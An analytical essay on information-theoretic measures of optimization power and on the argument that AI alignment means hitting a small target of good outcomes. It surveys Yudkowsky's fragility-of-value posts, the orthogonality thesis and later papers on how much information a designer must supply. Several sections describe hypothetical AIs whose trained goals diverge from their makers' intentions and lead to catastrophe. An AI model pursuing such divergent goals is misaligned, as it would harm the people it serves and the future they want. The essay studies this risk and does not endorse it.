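Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

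Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that receives its actions and gives it rewards. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The sum runs over all computable environments. Earning the maximum reward in an environment with a 3-bit program adds 1/8 to the agent's score, while doing so in one with a 10-bit program adds about 1/1,000.

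This measure handles gambles correctly because it uses expected rewards. It also covers many environments, so it describes what an agent could do rather than what the agent happened to achieve. However, the environments supply the goals, so the measure can't take an agent's own preferences as given.

It also depends on the *universal machine*, in effect the programming language, that determines the length of each program. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that one can always choose a machine on which a single environment dominates. His construction gives the favoured environment a one-bit program, and so a weight of 1/2. Every other program must begin with a long string of zeros. With ten or more zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. If the favoured environment is noughts and crosses, an agent that plays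 it perfectly and fails at everything else scores at least 1/2, while an agent that fails only at noughts and crosses scores less than 1/1,000.

Giving environments equal weight doesn't solve this. Hibbard also considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, with equal weight for all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because an environment's past contains no information about its future. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to environments with some regularity. Hibbard proposed writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language and setting a minimum length, so that a few very short programs couldn't dominate the measure.

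The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a score closer to Yudkowsky's. She treats an agent's whole *policy*, its rule for choosing actions on the basis of what it has observed, as the outcome. She then compares it with a random policy drawn from a distribution that favours simple programs. For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs about the world, the score is roughly the length of the shortest program that does at least as well. Kosoy subtracts the information needed to specify the goal and the beliefs:

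g = min K(π′) − K(U) − D<sub>KL</sub>(ζ<sub>0</sub> ‖ ζ)

The minimum ranges over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as the agent's policy. K(U) is the description length of the goal. The last term measures how far the agent's beliefs, ζ, depart from a standard simplicity-weighted set, ζ<sub>0</sub>. An observer may choose whatever goal and beliefs give the highest score.

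The subtraction rules out preferences invented to fit any behaviour, as Yudkowsky's message-length reply to Hanson does. Describing such preferences takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is near zero. The subtraction also makes scores comparable across goals. Suppose the shortest adequate program for each of two goals is a 1,000-bit general method with the goal written into it. If one goal takes 20 bits to describe and the other 500, the raw scores are 1,020 and 1,500, although the method is the same. After the subtraction, both scores are 1,000, assuming the beliefs add no bits.

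Kosoy worried at first that "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a short description, which would keep every score low. She therefore proposed penalizing programs for running time and memory as well as length. She later concluded that penalizing length alone also works, because the standard beliefs are uncomputable and no program can find the best policy for them. Kosoy claims that changing the universal machine alters g by at most a constant, whereas it can completely reorder Legg and Hutter's scores. This is an advantage for very high scores, but the constant can be large compared with a particular agent's score.

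An observer can also judge goals by how well they predict behaviour. One of Armstrong's readers suggested in 2012 that an optimizer might choose option A over option B with odds of e<sup>λ(U(A) − U(B))</sup>, so that a larger λ means a stronger preference for better options. The observer could estimate λ from the optimizer's choices, but λ, like Wentworth's bits, depends on the unit of utility.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a similar model of choice but scores how much better the model predicts the agent's choices than an assumption of random choice does. Suppose an experimenter puts cheese in a random arm of a two-armed maze. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the assumption that it wants cheese predicts each choice with certainty instead of with a probability of 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five scores 0.28 bits, and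 one that always turns left scores zero. Multiplying the value of cheese by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller λ compensates.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares this approach with a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than "just a device". They give simpler goals a higher prior probability, much as Kosoy penalizes complicated ones. Both methods measure how well a goal explains what a system does, so a mouse and a superintelligence can get the same score if each always chooses the better of two options.

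### Convergence instead of a baseline

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by convergence from many starting points, even after a disturbance, rather than by the improbability of the final state. Using this definition therefore doesn't require imagining a world without the agent.

His simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the guess, the program still arrives at 1.414, as long as the new number is positive and not too large. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Similarly, if somebody removes a few walls overnight from a house under construction, the builders put them back the next day. A satellite doesn't optimize in this sense, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

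Flint describes such systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a push, but a robot programmed to put the ball there can also lift it over a barrier. *Duality* is how clearly the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase is easy to divide this way, unlike a growing tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would make the system pursue a different target just as well. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot move the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change would make the ball roll to a different place.

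None of these dimensions gives a single number, and Flint's definition still requires the target to be small compared with the range of starting points. A reader asked whether a target one state smaller than the whole space would qualify, and whether to calculate the ratio of the two sizes. If 1,024 equally weighted starting states all lead to one final state, the ratio is 1,024 to 1, or 10 bits.

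In an infinite space, calling one set of outcomes "smaller" than another requires a definition. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a square-root program may start from any positive number and finish in a small interval around the answer. The interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line, so counting numbers can't show that the program has narrowed anything down. Measuring lengths doesn't give a usable ratio either, because the positive line is infinitely long. To get a finite number of bits, somebody has to assign probabilities to the starting points, and that choice affects the score just as the choice of baseline does in Yudkowsky's measure.

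## How alignment came to be described as hitting a small target

None of these measures shows whether a system's goals are good. Yudkowsky had been working on that question for years before he proposed his own measure, and he already discussed it in terms of optimization. In 2004 he wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "AI" for the machine he had in mind. He used "*Friendly* AI" to mean a self-improving general intelligence whose creation turns out well.

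Two years later, Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He presented the task as choosing an optimization process that is powerful enough and has a suitable target. He also warned against inferring what an AI *will* do from what it *could* do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* gives more realistic examples, such as arguing that nobody should build an AI because it could wipe out humanity, or that somebody should because it could save millions of lives with new medicines. Both arguments rest on the unstated assumption that the AI would choose to do these things.

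The draft is two years older than the measure, so the idea of alignment as choosing the right target can't have come from the measure.

In June 2008, Yudkowsky considered the possible minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. He wrote that any claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. These bits measure the length of a mind's description, not how much it achieves. The number of possible minds also doesn't show how common any kind of mind is, since it would be the same whether only one of them was Friendly or all but one were.

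Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement, describes a billion two-way design choices, which give at least 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> minds. It adds that people can still ask what most minds are like. If most have some unwelcome property, an unusual design may still lack it. On this view, a vast space is a reason to expect that a Friendly AI is possible and a reason not to expect one by default.

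Yudkowsky's September 2008 post *Optimization* contains both the measure and the warning about goals. It opens with Richard Dawkins's remark that, however many ways there are of being alive, "there are vastly more ways of being dead". Several paragraphs after giving the formula for the measure, Yudkowsky warned that some possible minds will steer toward futures that are not good. He didn't derive this warning from the formula, and he didn't estimate the size of the set of good futures or the chance that an AI would miss it.

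### Values that are almost right

Yudkowsky argued from examples that nearly correct goals could still lead to a worthless future. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then basing the innate values of more intelligent machines on that recognition. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Magical Categories* reports Hibbard's indignant reply that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build in the recognition of human expressions. Counting possible galaxies doesn't settle this disagreement, because it was about what the AI would learn to want.

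*Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky published in January 2009, makes the general claim. A future will contain "almost nothing of worth", he wrote, unless a goal system with detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals shapes it. He imagined three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time.
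- A mind that values the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, has the feelings and does none of the things.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this one was possible.

He claimed that there was more than one value whose absence would be fatal, but not that this was true of every value. He was also happy to imagine a future that didn't look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible lives. There might therefore be an enormous number of good futures, yet they could still be a tiny share of all possible futures.

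The post doesn't measure optimization in bits or give a baseline distribution. It comes closest to the measure where Yudkowsky remarks that moving away from human morals toward improvement "rather than entropy" requires a criterion of improvement. He had called optimization a kind of negative entropy the year before, but here he uses "entropy" only as a metaphor. He also wrote that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. That is a claim about proportions, but he didn't specify how to count the maximizers. He said that the full defence would take him through 75% of his earlier posts, and that he was only delivering the conclusion.

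He returned to the subject in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, which he shortened for a conference as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes his best-known comparison. Dialling nine of the ten digits in his phone number correctly may not reach a person who is 90% similar to him. Ninety other numbers differ from his in exactly one digit.

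The comparison concerns what happens near the target, which is separate from the target's size. Suppose the target is every ten-digit number whose digits add up to an even number. Half of all ten-digit numbers are on target, so hitting it takes only one bit of optimization, but changing any digit of an on-target number by one always misses. By contrast, a mountain's summit is a tiny part of the mountain, but a climber who stops a metre short has lost almost nothing. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore evidence that value is fragile, and the 2008 measure does not capture fragility.

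### "Extra optimization power"

The measure's vocabulary came up again in October 2013, in a conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, answered questions from Holden Karnofsky, who assessed charities for donors, and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser rather than Yudkowsky uses the phrase "extra optimization power".

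Muehlhauser was explaining why MIRI had turned to technical research. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems, and he gave two examples. The first was how "worse-than-paperclipping" AIs are distributed around Friendly ones in mind design space. A *paperclip maximizer* is a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which leaves a universe of no value. A worse AI might, for instance, have nearly human values and keep people alive in misery. The second example was how much more optimization power it takes to get past such AIs to a Friendly one, after someone has applied enough to get artificial general intelligence (AGI).

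The second question has an exact meaning under the 2008 measure, if somebody supplies a baseline distribution over designs:

extra bits = −log<sub>2</sub> P(Friendly | AGI)

Suppose one design in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, is an AGI, and one AGI in 1,024 is Friendly. Reaching an AGI then takes 20 bits, and reaching a Friendly one takes 30, or 10 more. Muehlhauser gave no such numbers, and he may not have been thinking of bits. He spoke of optimization power that people "put in", and he was about to start a reading group on a near-complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where "optimization power" means design effort. The number of bits doesn't determine that effort, since ten extra bits could take a week of work or a century.

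Much of the conversation was about how reliable a design has to be. Yudkowsky feared that an error in the part of an AI that controls self-modification could permanently change the system's purpose. Success in 10,000 simulated trials wouldn't reassure him, because the real world isn't drawn from the same distribution as the simulations. Steinhardt wasn't convinced that builders must design for safety from the start. He thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later builders could add it. Neither based his argument on the size of a target, although both were discussing how hard it would be to build a safe AI.

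### The argument in premises

These texts contain the parts of an argument that one can reconstruct as follows:

1. The space of possible outcomes is enormous.
2. Only a tiny region of it is good by human values.
3. A powerful optimizer brings about an outcome at or near the top of its own preference ordering.
4. If that ordering isn't matched to human values, the outcomes at its top lie outside the good region.
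5. Therefore, a good outcome requires somebody to specify the AI's goals precisely.

The 2008 measure bears most directly on the first two premises because it can express the size of a region. It does not show that the good region is tiny. The second premise also assumes that a single human ordering exists. Lara Foster, a commenter on *Optimization*, doubted this. She thought people often have circular preferences, for example when they tire of security, seek adventure and then want security again. People's wishes also conflict, and she saw no reason to expect anyone to like the sum of them.

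Another commenter, Roko, argued that a car maker can describe a good car, but the people who start a transformation of the world lack the concepts to describe the result they want. Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge usually opens new paths to old goals. For example, people who dig miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes are steering toward the same region as candle makers. He admitted that he was setting aside cases where the goals themselves need restating in new concepts.

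The third premise is about capability. The fourth depends on how often AIs have badly matched goals, and for this the texts rely on the *orthogonality thesis*. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Orthogonality thesis*, defines it as the view that an intelligent agent could in principle combine any level of cognitive ability with any ultimate goals. This makes a brilliant paperclip maximizer possible, but not necessarily likely. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, claimed only that the result *could* be disastrous if people couldn't stop an AI from achieving its goals and those goals differed from ours. The fourth premise requires the stronger claim that the result *would* be disastrous.

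The word "specify" in the conclusion can also mislead, because it suggests that programmers would write out a list of values. In the 2011 paper, Yudkowsky instead recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" and thought the problem could be solved, though not simply.

### Outcomes, goals and minds

The argument involves three spaces, each of which needs its own probability distribution. The first two premises concern outcomes. The next two concern goals, meaning the orderings an AI might have. The conclusion is advice to builders, who produce programs, which are points in mind design space, and determine orderings and outcomes only indirectly.

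Suppose a future can have or lack each of the three values from *Value is Fragile*, so that it is varied or repetitive, real or illusory, and conscious or not. This gives eight outcomes. If only the outcome with all three values is good, and all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the good outcome has a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits.

If a goal is a ranking of the eight outcomes without ties, there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 40,320, possible goals. The good outcome comes first in 5,040 of them, or 1/8. If every ranking is equally likely and the AI always gets its first choice, it reaches the good outcome one time in eight, the same as a random draw from the outcomes. The two fractions agree because each outcome is equally likely to be ranked first. If three of the eight outcomes were good, both fractions would be 3/8.

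This agreement, which makes it easy to treat the spaces as one, holds only if all orderings are equally likely. Suppose training has a 90% chance of giving the AI each of the three values, independently, and the AI reaches the good outcome only if it has all three. Its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, even though the good outcome is still one of eight. With a hundred values instead of three, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. That is low, but still more than 10<sup>25</sup> times the chance of picking the good outcome at random from the 2<sup>100</sup> outcomes.

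The distribution over programs can give another figure, because many programs can have the same goal and builders don't choose among programs at random. If a company is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 programs, and 600 of them rank the good outcome first, the chance of a good result is 60%.

| Space | What it contains | Distribution needed | Chance of the good result with three values |
|---|---|---|---|
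| Outcome space | Ways the world could turn out | How likely each outcome is without optimization | 1/8 |
| Goal space | Orderings an AI could have | How likely an AI is to have each ordering | 1/8 if all orderings are equally likely, 73% with the training described |
| Mind design space | Programs | How likely builders are to produce each program | 60% if 600 of the 1,000 programs rank it first |

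The example also shows that "matched" in the fourth premise has to mean agreeing on the best outcome, not on the whole ranking. If humans rank all eight outcomes, only one of the 40,320 possible orderings agrees with theirs completely, but another 5,039 also put the good outcome first. An AI with one of those other orderings has different values from humans but can still bring about the future they most want.

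However, a nearly right ordering can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose an AI wants a varied and real future but doesn't care whether anyone is conscious. Two of the eight outcomes tie for first in its ordering, and one of them is good. If it chose between them at random, it would pick the good one half the time. But if conscious beings use any resources it could use for its other goals, it will always choose the future without them.

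LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, "a random AGI is highly unlikely" to maximize them. This infers how often AIs have a goal from how long a description the goal needs. The inference works if simpler goals are more likely, since a goal that takes 100 bits to describe then has a probability of very roughly 2<sup>−100</sup>. It doesn't work for an AI whose builders are aiming at human values, because people can reach a rare result by designing for it, as Toyota does with its cars. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the same point about the best futures, using aircraft as its example.

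Yudkowsky's wiki page on *complexity of value* relies less on a random draw. He wrote there that the possibility of paperclip maximizers doesn't by itself make a nice AI hard to build, and that building one might not be especially hard if the right goal were scarcely more complicated than maximizing diamonds. He expected difficulty because niceness takes a lot of work to specify, not because AIs naturally want to be nasty. It is a separate question how many bits that work involves and whether builders must supply all of them.

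### Training in place of a random draw

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the best-known recent version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their account of intelligence as prediction and steering serves as the third premise, since a mind that predicts and steers well enough gets what it wants. The account doesn't specify what the mind steers toward, so the case for catastrophe needs a separate argument about goals.

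Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting vast numbers of internal values until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its preferences into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind trained this way will end up wanting things other than what its makers trained it for. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Most people who learn what natural selection favoured don't respond by having as many children as they can. Similarly, an AI might understand exactly what its makers wanted without caring about it.

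This version doesn't require all goals to be equally likely, so the aircraft example doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that people sometimes hit tiny targets by aiming at them, and reply that current training doesn't aim an AI's preferences well enough. They can also accept that training makes good goals far more likely than a random draw does. In the example with a hundred values, training improved the odds by a factor of more than 10<sup>25</sup>, but the AI's chance of success was still only about 1 in 38,000. That result depends on assuming that training gets each value right only nine times in ten, that its errors are independent, and that a single missing value is fatal.

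## Target size and the information needed to hit it

Builders who want a particular result have to supply whatever information their machine doesn't already have. The size of the target alone doesn't determine how much that is. If only one outcome in 2<sup>n</sup> is good enough, the builders don't necessarily have to supply n bits of instruction, because the machine may already have some of the information.

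Two strings of 10 million binary digits show that this doesn't follow. One is all zeros, and the other records 10 million tosses of a fair coin. If all strings are equally likely, producing either one scores 10 million bits. But a programmer can specify the zeros with "print 0 ten million times", which is 25 characters, or 200 bits at 8 bits each. She will almost certainly need a program about as long as the string itself to specify the coin tosses.

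Counting the possible descriptions explains the "almost certainly". There are fewer than 2<sup>m</sup> descriptions shorter than m bits, and each picks out at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The string of zeros is one of the exceptions, which is why Ord's tiny target was easy to hit.

The n-bit figure is correct when the machine must be ready for any target. Suppose a factory's customers may order any of 2<sup>n</sup> strings, all equally likely, and the factory must deliver exactly the string each customer wants. An order must then be about n bits long, because if there were fewer possible orders than strings, two customers who wanted different strings would have to send the same order. The length depends on how many requests the factory must tell apart, not on how rare each string is.

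Most targets contain more than one outcome, and a builder needs to hit only one of them. Suppose she and the machine share a long list of random strings, and one string in 1,024 is good enough. The first good one will probably be among the first few thousand, so she can send its position in roughly 10 bits. This works however complicated the definition of "good enough" is, as long as she can recognize a good string. With such a list, about n bits are enough for an n-bit target, and a simple target may need far fewer. But to find the right message for a 100-bit target, she would have to look through about 10<sup>30</sup> strings.

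### When the two numbers agree

The two strings get different scores if the baseline makes simple strings more likely. One such baseline is the output of a computer running random bits, where each program of K bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−K</sup>. A string whose shortest program has K bits then has at least that probability. Longer programs can also produce it, but together they raise its probability by no more than a constant factor. The string's score is therefore close to K, its description length.

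| Target | Score if all strings are equally likely | Description length | Score if simpler strings are more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million zeros | 10 million bits | About 200 bits | About 200 bits |
| 10 million coin tosses | 10 million bits | About 10 million bits | About 10 million bits |

On this baseline, an n-bit string does need about n bits of instruction. But the baseline itself comes from description lengths, so the agreement is not evidence about what builders have to do. The baseline also depends on the machine. If the machine's disk already holds the record of the coin tosses, "print file 7" is a complete description.

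### What an observation can add

A machine can also get information by observing the world. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much this can help. They measure a controller's success by how much it reduces the entropy of the thing it controls. They compare controllers that observe before acting with blind ones, which act the same way whatever state the thing is in, like a hand brake. Their limit is

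ΔH ≤ ΔH<sub>blind</sub> + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy a controller achieves, and ΔH<sub>blind</sub> is the largest reduction any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. X is the initial state and C is the controller's action. I(X; C) is their *mutual information*, the number of bits the action reveals about the state. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind controller could.

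Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after a flip. A controller that looks first can flip the switch whenever it is at 1, so it always ends at 0. Observing one bit lets the controller remove one bit of uncertainty. If the controller could force the switch to 0 from either position, it wouldn't need to look.

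The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) groups the occasions on which a controller takes the same action. Within each group, the controller acts as a blind one would, but starts from a narrower range of states. An observing controller can therefore be treated as a collection of blind ones, none of which can beat the best blind controller. Any advantage it has over the best blind controller comes from sorting the states into groups, which accounts for the mutual information.

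Controllers often achieve less than the limit allows. *Proof Explained*, a LessWrong guide to the theorem, describes a computer that holds a random 5-bit string. If a player enters the same string, the computer changes it to 00000; otherwise, it leaves the string alone. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a fall of 2.17. A player who sees none of the bits can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit, whatever the starting distribution. The theorem therefore implies that the player who sees four bits has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, although he has 4.

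In a chaotic system, a controller may need to keep observing just to stop its uncertainty from growing. If the system doubles any small uncertainty at every step, and the available actions don't prevent this, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty constant.

The theorem covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for a series of actions very weak, because it ignores the connection between earlier observations and the current action, and some strategies may violate it. Entropy also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A controller that always sets Yudkowsky's switch to destroy the world removes as much entropy as one that always sets it to save the world.

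*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a broader class of costs. Some LessWrong readers tried replacing entropy with expected utility, but the limit became trivial. The blind controller may start in any state, so it can start in the one that offers the largest possible gain and take the best action there, and no observation could improve on that.

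A research fellow at Dovetail published a version of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem for goals in 2026, with substantial help from AI models on the proofs. It compares an agent with blind agents in the *same* circumstances. Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one when it is dry. A blind agent can succeed at most half the time, which leaves its results one bit of KL divergence away from certain success. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather. The original theorem sets no minimum here, because a blind agent can produce a perfectly predictable result by staying at home and always failing. For agents that sometimes fail, the new theorem needs a correction term.

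### Fifty bits that unlock a million

In 2023 Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. In his measure, a system receives a randomly chosen goal, and its optimization is the number of bits an observer could learn about that goal from the outcome. A system that can reliably produce any of 1,024 distinguishable outcomes on request has 10 bits of optimization.

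The conjecture is false. Wentworth's counterexample, which built on a reader's suggestions, is a device that passes on a million-bit message if it comes with the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A system that knows the password controls about a million bits, while one that has to guess it guesses correctly about once in 2<sup>50</sup> attempts and controls about a billionth of a bit on average.

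One observed bit can add arbitrarily many bits of optimization. Suppose a device accepts million-bit numbers, but either only even ones or only odd ones. A system that doesn't know which kind the device accepts will fail half the time, so it controls about 500,000 bits on average. After observing one bit to learn which kind, it controls 999,999. The gain grows without limit as the numbers get longer.

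This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, partly because they measure something else. They give full credit to a controller that always produces the same outcome, whereas Wentworth counts how many different outcomes a system can produce on request. They also use a different baseline. Wentworth's blind system faces a random password, but theirs may start from any distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be a particular number. In that case, it can enter the number without looking and control the whole message.

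Another game from *Proof Explained* shows the effect of the baseline. In this game, a wrong guess makes the computer replace its string with a random one other than 00000. Suppose the string is equally likely to be either of two candidates. A player who sees which one it is can always produce 00000, so one observed bit removes one bit of entropy. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.48. The observation is therefore worth about 3.48 bits compared with acting blindly from the same position. It is worth only 1 bit by Touchette and Lloyd's standard, because the best blind result across all starting positions is to leave the entropy unchanged.

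The password is also valuable only because somebody has built the device. In a later discussion, a commenter considered a thief who takes over a top player's online game account by learning a 40-bit password, and objected that the password would be useless to a thief who didn't already know a lot about the game. The post's author agreed that a complete, uncompressed list of a world's rules, together with the password, would contain more bits than the thief gains. But rules are often regular enough to have a short description, so a little knowledge can still produce a large gain.

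### Bits lost over a distance

Wentworth also proved a limit on what an optimizer can achieve far away. He measures its effect in bits, as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and some reference distribution. Suppose an optimizer affects distant things only through a chain of intermediate steps, and each step responds to the one before it in the same way with or without the optimizer. The number of bits can then fall along the chain but never rise. A reader pointed out that this is a textbook result, closely related to the second law of thermodynamics.

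One illustration is a computer game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, so a player can supply 36 million bits in an hour. Any outcome the player can guarantee in that time would have at least a 1 in 2<sup>36,000,000</sup> chance of happening if he pressed buttons at random. Readers objected that a player who leaves the keyboard doesn't press buttons at random. If the baseline is no input at all, a single keystroke counts as infinitely many bits of optimization, and the theorem sets no limit.

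Another reader imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which transforms the world. If the code is 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, the chance of typing it at random is 2<sup>−8,000</sup>. The transformation therefore scores at most 8,000 bits against random typing, however much of the world it changes. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the sender hasn't chosen the superintelligence's goal, and that choosing a particular goal would take more bits.

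In this setting, an n-bit target does need n bits of instruction. If random code produces a good future with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, any code that is certain to produce one must be at least n bits long. This probability depends on what the server, and everything connected to it, would do with the code, and is not the share of atomic arrangements that are good.

The theorem doesn't apply if the optimizer can observe the thing it is acting on. A controller that looks at the switch and flips it only when it is at 1 will flip it half the time, as a coin-tossing controller would. Its actions on their own therefore score zero bits, but the switch always ends at 0, which scores one bit. The switch doesn't respond to a flip as it does under random flipping, because this controller's flips always move it from 1 to 0.

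### Pointing at human values

An AI that can study people is like the controller that looks at the switch. It can learn much of what it needs to know about human values from the world, so its builders might only have to tell it where to look. If the record of 10 million coin tosses is in one of a million files on a machine, a builder can specify the whole record with a 20-bit file number. Similarly, a short instruction might specify human values by pointing to people or to what they have written.

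Vladimir Nesov, one of Yudkowsky's readers, asked in the comments on *Optimization* in September 2008 whether an AI could work out an idealized version of what humans want just by looking for a simple utility function behind the facts it observed. Nesov had once leaned toward this view, but he had come to think that the AI would need at least some directions specific to humans. One difficulty was distinguishing what people want for its own sake from what they want only as a means in their present circumstances. For example, an AI that watched people commute by train every morning might conclude that they valued the train ride itself rather than getting to work.

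The pointer must also specify what the AI should do with the values it finds. Lara Foster feared that an AI that maximized human utility would take away people's freedom to run their own lives, including the freedom to make mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason the problem wasn't trivial. People value autonomy, but they wouldn't want an AI to maximize it by choosing the exact course of their lives.

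Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse how much information a designer has to supply. In their model, a designer sends a very capable agent a message about her preferences, and the agent uses it to construct an objective that scores outcomes. If r\* is the designer's true reward function, r̂ is the agent's approximation and k is the length of the message in bits, then

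k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

An approximation that carries 1,000 bits of information about the true reward therefore requires a message of at least 1,000 bits. If the message length can vary, the average length can be slightly lower, but not below about 989 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that, under conditions they consider natural, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. The designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to avoid this without limiting the agent's abilities.

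Marklund and colleagues expect random behaviour to be safe, so their argument doesn't depend on good outcomes being rare among all possible outcomes. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that maximized a random reward function might rearrange the whole world. The designer needs so much information because the agent is so competent. They also show that, under their conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes.

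A designer could give an AI a short pointer to a library without violating this limit, because the library would count as part of the message. In the model, the agent's objective can reflect the designer's preferences only through the message, which includes any data about human choices that the agent uses. A million books of a million bytes each can hold up to 8 trillion bits, and the designer doesn't have to write any of them. But many of those bits have nothing to do with what people value, so the library's size doesn't show that it contains enough of the right information.

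Having enough information wouldn't be sufficient to solve the problem. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that getting bits about human values and being able to aim an AI at anything are different problems. Pointing a camera at almost any part of today's world would provide such bits, the participant said, but nobody knows how to use them to select an AI that will bring about a particular future. A second participant replied that a bit is the ability to halve a search space, so information that can't narrow the search isn't really about values. The first answered that a channel's capacity only limits how much people can communicate, and that two people with a fast connection but no common language would still need a translator. The second then said that the hard part was getting bits that are actually "about" human values, rather than getting enough bits.

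In the model used by Marklund and colleagues, one agent could maximize the designer's true reward and another its exact negative. Both objectives contain the same amount of information about what she wants, because changing the sign turns one into the other. Both therefore meet the same minimum message length, even though the second agent seeks the futures she would like least. A pointer to human values therefore has to determine what the AI aims for, as well as what it knows.

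## Whether good outcomes are a small region

A short message can sometimes direct a machine to a tiny target, so a small region of good outcomes wouldn't by itself make alignment hard. The small-target argument still depends on the region being small, and nobody has measured its size. Measuring it would require a human ordering of possible futures, a threshold for an acceptable one, and a baseline distribution. Yudkowsky admitted in *Optimization* that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains. Any figure for the region's size is therefore an illustration, but illustrations can show how much the estimate depends on each choice.

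People rank possible futures differently, so someone has to decide how to combine their rankings. Suppose three people each accept half of all possible futures, and their judgements are independent. If all three must accept a future for it to count as good, the good region is one future in eight, or 3 bits. If two are enough, it is half of all futures (1 bit), and if one is enough, it is seven in eight (0.19 bits). If a thousand such people each had a veto, the region would be 1,000 bits. Real judgements overlap heavily, since almost everyone rejects extinction, so the actual figure would be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

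### Three baselines

Almost no arrangement of the Earth's atoms contains a living person. If all arrangements are equally likely, the good region therefore takes an enormous number of bits. But the same is true of any future with people in it, including one under a cruel dictator. Nearly all the bits measure how rare an inhabited planet is, and only a few measure how rare a good one is among those. If every good future is an inhabited one, the two parts add:

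−log<sub>2</sub> P(good) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(inhabited) − log<sub>2</sub> P(good | inhabited)

The Earth already has people on it, so history has supplied the first term.

The figure is very different if the baseline starts from the world as it is. If the chance of another decent year is 99%, a decent year takes only about 0.01 bits of optimization.

The argument about AI depends on a third distribution, the probabilities of good and bad outcomes if somebody builds a powerful AI. This is the distribution people disagree about, and even an extremely pessimistic probability of a good outcome corresponds to only a few bits.

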